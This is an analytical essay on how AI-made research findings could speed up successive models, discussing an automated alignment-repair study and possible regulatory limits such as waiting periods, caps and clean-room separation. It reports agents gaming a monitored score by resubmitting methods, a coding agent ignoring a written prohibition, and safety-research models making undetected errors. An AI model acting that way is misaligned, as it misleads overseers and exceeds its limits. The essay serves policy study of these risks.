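*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, compared many language models' results on safety benchmarks with a general capability score based on standard tests. Many safety scores rose with capability, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Others did not, such as those on a test of dangerous knowledge about weapons, where more capable models tended to do worse because they knew more.

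These correlations mean that a company could present an ordinary capability improvement as safety work and cite a better safety score as evidence. They do not show that safety research makes models more capable, since a larger training run could raise both capability and safety scores.

### Agents that repair alignment failures

Agents can now do some safety research, which could speed up spillover. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten failures in small open models. One was sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user believes something else.

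Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety tests. For each test, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

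A rise from 60 to 80 percent closes half the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each test, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. Fractions of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.47 but a geometric mean of 0.33, so a method with those results ranks below one that closes 0.4 of the gap on every test. This discourages agents from improving results on one test while neglecting the rest.

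For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents found something better on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

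Another experiment tested whether human direction helps. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, by contrast, agents without human direction wasted days on weak ideas, probably because they lacked the reliable score that Chen's safety agents could follow. People had already supplied much of the judgement in Chen's experiment by choosing the tests.

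The evidence for commercial models is more limited. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65 percent in a simulated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, while Meta's Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the study did not test whether such gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

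A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues note that Wen and colleagues had also found cheating in earlier work in 2026.

The study cannot rule out that its methods also raise capability. It disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but one that improved these abilities would have passed. Some of the repairs would probably help with research. A model that admits uncertainty and doesn't cheat on tests, for example, gives its users more reliable findings.

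The search procedure may have wider uses than any one repair. Chen and colleagues published their code, and someone who replaced the safety tests with programming problems would have an automated search for capability improvements. Karpathy's autoresearch already works much the same way.

A model restricted to safety research could also make the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe, and these could make the laboratory confident in an unsafe successor.

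A regulator who wanted to slow the cycle might therefore limit the use of all AI-made findings, whatever their subject. Such limits can lengthen the delay before AI's help takes effect or lower the transmitted fraction, the share of that help that reaches the successor. Anthropic is testing a waiting period, and Amodei wants Congress to require a longer one. The other limits discussed here are hypothetical, though some partly resemble existing practices.

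### Waiting before using a new model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among his principles for legislation. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which absorbs neutrons so that fewer of them split other atoms. In Burtsev's terms, that would lower R, the further progress that each advance brings. A waiting period lengthens the time between rounds without changing R. A closer comparison is with delayed neutrons, the small share that emerge seconds after an atom splits and slow the reaction enough for operators to control it.

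The table shows the growth rate of an extra advance as a percentage of the rate without a wait. It uses the formula for very fast research, λ = ln(R)/τ, and assumes that R stays above one and that the wait adds its full length to the cycle.

| Development cycle without the wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 13 weeks | 87% | 60% | 50% |
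| 4 weeks | 67% | 32% | 24% |

A fixed wait, like the two-week approval described earlier, has its largest effect once AI has shortened the rest of the cycle.

A required wait may also add less delay than its official length. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the wait gives people time to study the new model. If a company already spent a week testing a model before letting researchers use it, a 14-day rule would add only one more week.

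Staff can also keep applying findings from older models during the wait, and adopt the new model's findings as soon as the wait ends. If the period begins only when training ends, a company could let researchers use a nearly finished version beforehand. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability and safety work. The article also compares the rule to written instructions for coding agents, and describes an agent that twice ignored a prohibition in capital letters.

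For safety research, the exemption provides a head start. Fourteen days is enough for five searches as long as Sonnet 5's, one after another.

A different rule could require laboratories to wait, say, 30 days before using a finding in a training run. Suppose a laboratory starts a large run every 26 weeks. Most findings would lose no time, because the wait would end before the next run began. Findings made in the last 30 days before a run, about one in six, would miss it and wait another 26 weeks. The average delay would still be 30 days, but a laboratory could avoid much of the loss by finishing its most promising searches more than 30 days before a run. Safety repairs would need an exemption, because otherwise an urgent repair could also miss a run.

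### A cap on findings per training run

A cap on the number of AI-made findings in each run would lower the transmitted fraction. If ten findings were equally valuable, a cap of three would let through 30 percent of the benefit. But in the earlier example, where ten findings were worth from 1 to 50 points each, the best three made up 80 percent of the value and the best two 70 percent. In the example based on Burtsev's model, amplification required a transmitted fraction of more than two-thirds, so to stop it the regulator would have to allow only one finding per run.

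A cap would restrict automated searches even less, because they already discard nearly everything they try. Chen and colleagues' agents tried about 150 methods for each good one they found for a failure, so a limit of one method per failure would not have affected the result.

As the number of useful findings from AI grew, a fixed cap would let a laboratory use a smaller share of them. But the laboratory would also have more to choose from, so the ones it used might improve every year.

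The simplest way to evade a cap is to combine findings. Karpathy could have submitted his 20 changes as one new version of the training code. Capping lines of code instead would not work either, since the Lion optimizer is only three lines long.

A cap on the number of findings used to train a successor could harm safety work if safety findings counted toward it. A training team would probably choose changes with a measured gain in speed or test scores and postpone a repair for a rare failure. Exempting safety findings would protect such repairs but give staff another reason to describe capability work as safety work.

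### A minimum gap between training runs

Requiring a minimum time between large training runs would add delay. The closest real example is Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

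Postponing one run delays the schedule but does not permanently lower the growth rate. If every 26-week cycle became 32 weeks long, the growth rate of an extra advance would fall by about 19 percent in the fast-research example. Each postponed run could still use findings from the additional six weeks, so each successor would include more improvements.

Research also continues between large runs. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic continued small-scale internal research during its delay. Under a permanent rule, a company could put more effort into post-training, which improves an existing model, or keep one long run going and change its settings partway through. Extending the rule to post-training would close the first loophole but also delay safety repairs, which are often made through post-training.

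Outsiders cannot easily check a voluntary postponement. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin in January. It accepts that Anthropic did move something, because the company's share-sale filing in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A mandatory gap would be easier to enforce, since an inspector would need only the dates of large runs and records of how the company used its chips.

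### An explanation written by a person

Another rule could require a person to write down why a finding works before the laboratory adopts it. Writing the explanation would take time, and useful findings that nobody could explain would not be passed on to the successor.

Chen and colleagues' system already requires explanations, though AI writes them. Before training a model, each agent must write a short paper that gives the motivation, data, loss and settings of its method and cites at least five earlier works. The system then locks the text so the agent cannot change its reasons to fit the result. A monitor compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if the two differ in any important way or if the paper omits a detail needed to repeat the work.

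A person could evade the rule by signing an explanation that an AI system wrote. To make this harder, the laboratory could ask her to predict the result of a new test, as in the data-filter example. She could also get that prediction from the AI, so the laboratory would have to question her without access to the AI, which would take longer.

If each explanation took an hour, one person would need about 40 working weeks to explain all 1,601 methods in the study, but little more than a working day to explain only the winning methods for the ten failures. The rule would therefore take little time to follow if it applied only to findings that the laboratory was about to adopt.

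A rule that demanded a full explanation could still block good work. It might have kept out Swish, for example, and it might also keep out safety repairs. Chen and colleagues found that the agents' methods became more complex during each search and that later methods tended to score higher, so the best repairs may be among the hardest to explain.

### Records of AI origin

Recording which findings came from AI would by itself cause almost no delay and would not change the transmitted fraction. But a regulator would need such records to enforce a cap or waiting period that applied only to AI-made findings.

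When agents do the work, software can create the record automatically. In Chen and colleagues' system, each paper receives a permanent identifier, and the monitor's approval covers only the exact code it checked. Conversations are harder to track. A researcher might hear a vague suggestion from an assistant and propose a better version a few days later, sincerely believing it was her own. Chen and colleagues also had to distinguish people's ideas from AI's in their study. Their human participants could use AI to find papers and write up an idea, as long as the concept was their own.

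Records of an AI system's role in research are probably most accurate when they have no consequences. If limits cap or delay the use of AI-made findings, staff have a reason to leave the AI's role out of the records. For safety research, the direct burden of keeping these records is mostly paperwork, although a complete list of a company's best methods would also be valuable to thieves.

### Could separate teams keep findings apart?

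In the early 1980s, companies that wanted to sell computers compatible with IBM's needed their own version of the BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine. Copying IBM's code would have infringed its copyright, so Compaq, and later Phoenix Technologies, used a method called clean-room design. One group of engineers studied IBM's program and described what it did, and another group, who had never seen the code, wrote a new program from the description.

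An AI laboratory could similarly let a safety team use its newest frozen model while a separate team trained the successor without access to the model or its findings. If this worked, it would lower the transmitted fraction for capability findings.

However, clean-room design deliberately lets ideas through, because copyright protects code but not the function it performs. A limit on findings would have to keep the ideas from reaching the training team, which would be hard because someone could describe Lion's main idea in one sentence without passing on any code.

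The training team would also need some of the safety team's results, because a repair makes the successor safer only if someone applies it. Reviewers would have to approve repairs and hold back capability findings, and their reviews would cause further delay. Reviewers in 2017 would probably have classified RLHF as safety research and approved it.

Separation could harm safety research more than the other limits would. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. Mynavi News reports that more than 100 others are due to follow. These staff bring expertise that safety research needs, and a strict separation would prevent such moves or stop people from returning to their old teams.

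Moving staff also exposes a weakness in every limit on adoption. A researcher who has seen a better learning-rate schedule will remember it even after the company withdraws access to the model. The BIOS companies avoided this problem by choosing engineers who had never seen IBM's code. At an AI laboratory, the person who rejects or postpones a finding has usually already read it. She could plan experiments around it during a waiting period, or later propose a variation that she believes is her own.

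Even a short hint about a finding can help a researcher rediscover it. If she knows only that some training schedule saves a tenth of the computing power, she has a good reason to keep looking for it. Knowing which methods failed also spares her from trying them. It is therefore easier to keep a finding from her than to control how she uses it. A waiting period on a new model partly achieves this, because staff cannot misuse capability findings that the model has not yet produced, though safety research during the wait could still produce some.

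### Anthropic's redactions as a limit on findings

Anthropic's redactions in METR's report limit what competitors can learn from the company's research. In the statement published by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said the redacted details are "commercially sensitive" and that explaining what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that concern METR. He believes Anthropic made the right decision but says the company is still assessing the pros and cons.

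The safety argument is reasonable, since no later rule could make competitors forget what they had read. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

The redactions do not slow Anthropic's own cycle, because its staff can still use the redacted material, but they could slow other laboratories. In the earlier example of three laboratories, the figure for the whole field was 1.2. If one laboratory hid all its findings but continued to learn from the other two, the figure would fall to 0.95, just below the threshold for amplification. If it hid only half of what the others would have learned, the figure would be about 1.10 and the amplification would continue. But redacting one report may hide only a small part of what a company knows, and employees who move to a competitor also take ideas with them.

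METR found no convincing evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would significantly hold Anthropic back within 12 months, though it warned that it might have missed some. If nothing else is about to slow the cycle, removing people from it would speed it up more. METR's conclusions are harder to check because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

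Companies also have reasons to restrict what evaluators see. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators would need that access to enforce a cap or check records of which findings came from AI, since outsiders cannot see which findings go into a training run.

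Withholding all research would slow safety work too. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which companies publish safety methods and competitors adopt them. Chen and colleagues published the code for their automated researchers, while Anthropic withheld the evidence about what speeds up its research. Anthropic would have to recognise which safety methods also make models more capable, as RLHF did, before releasing them if it wanted to keep publishing safety work without helping competitors build more capable models.
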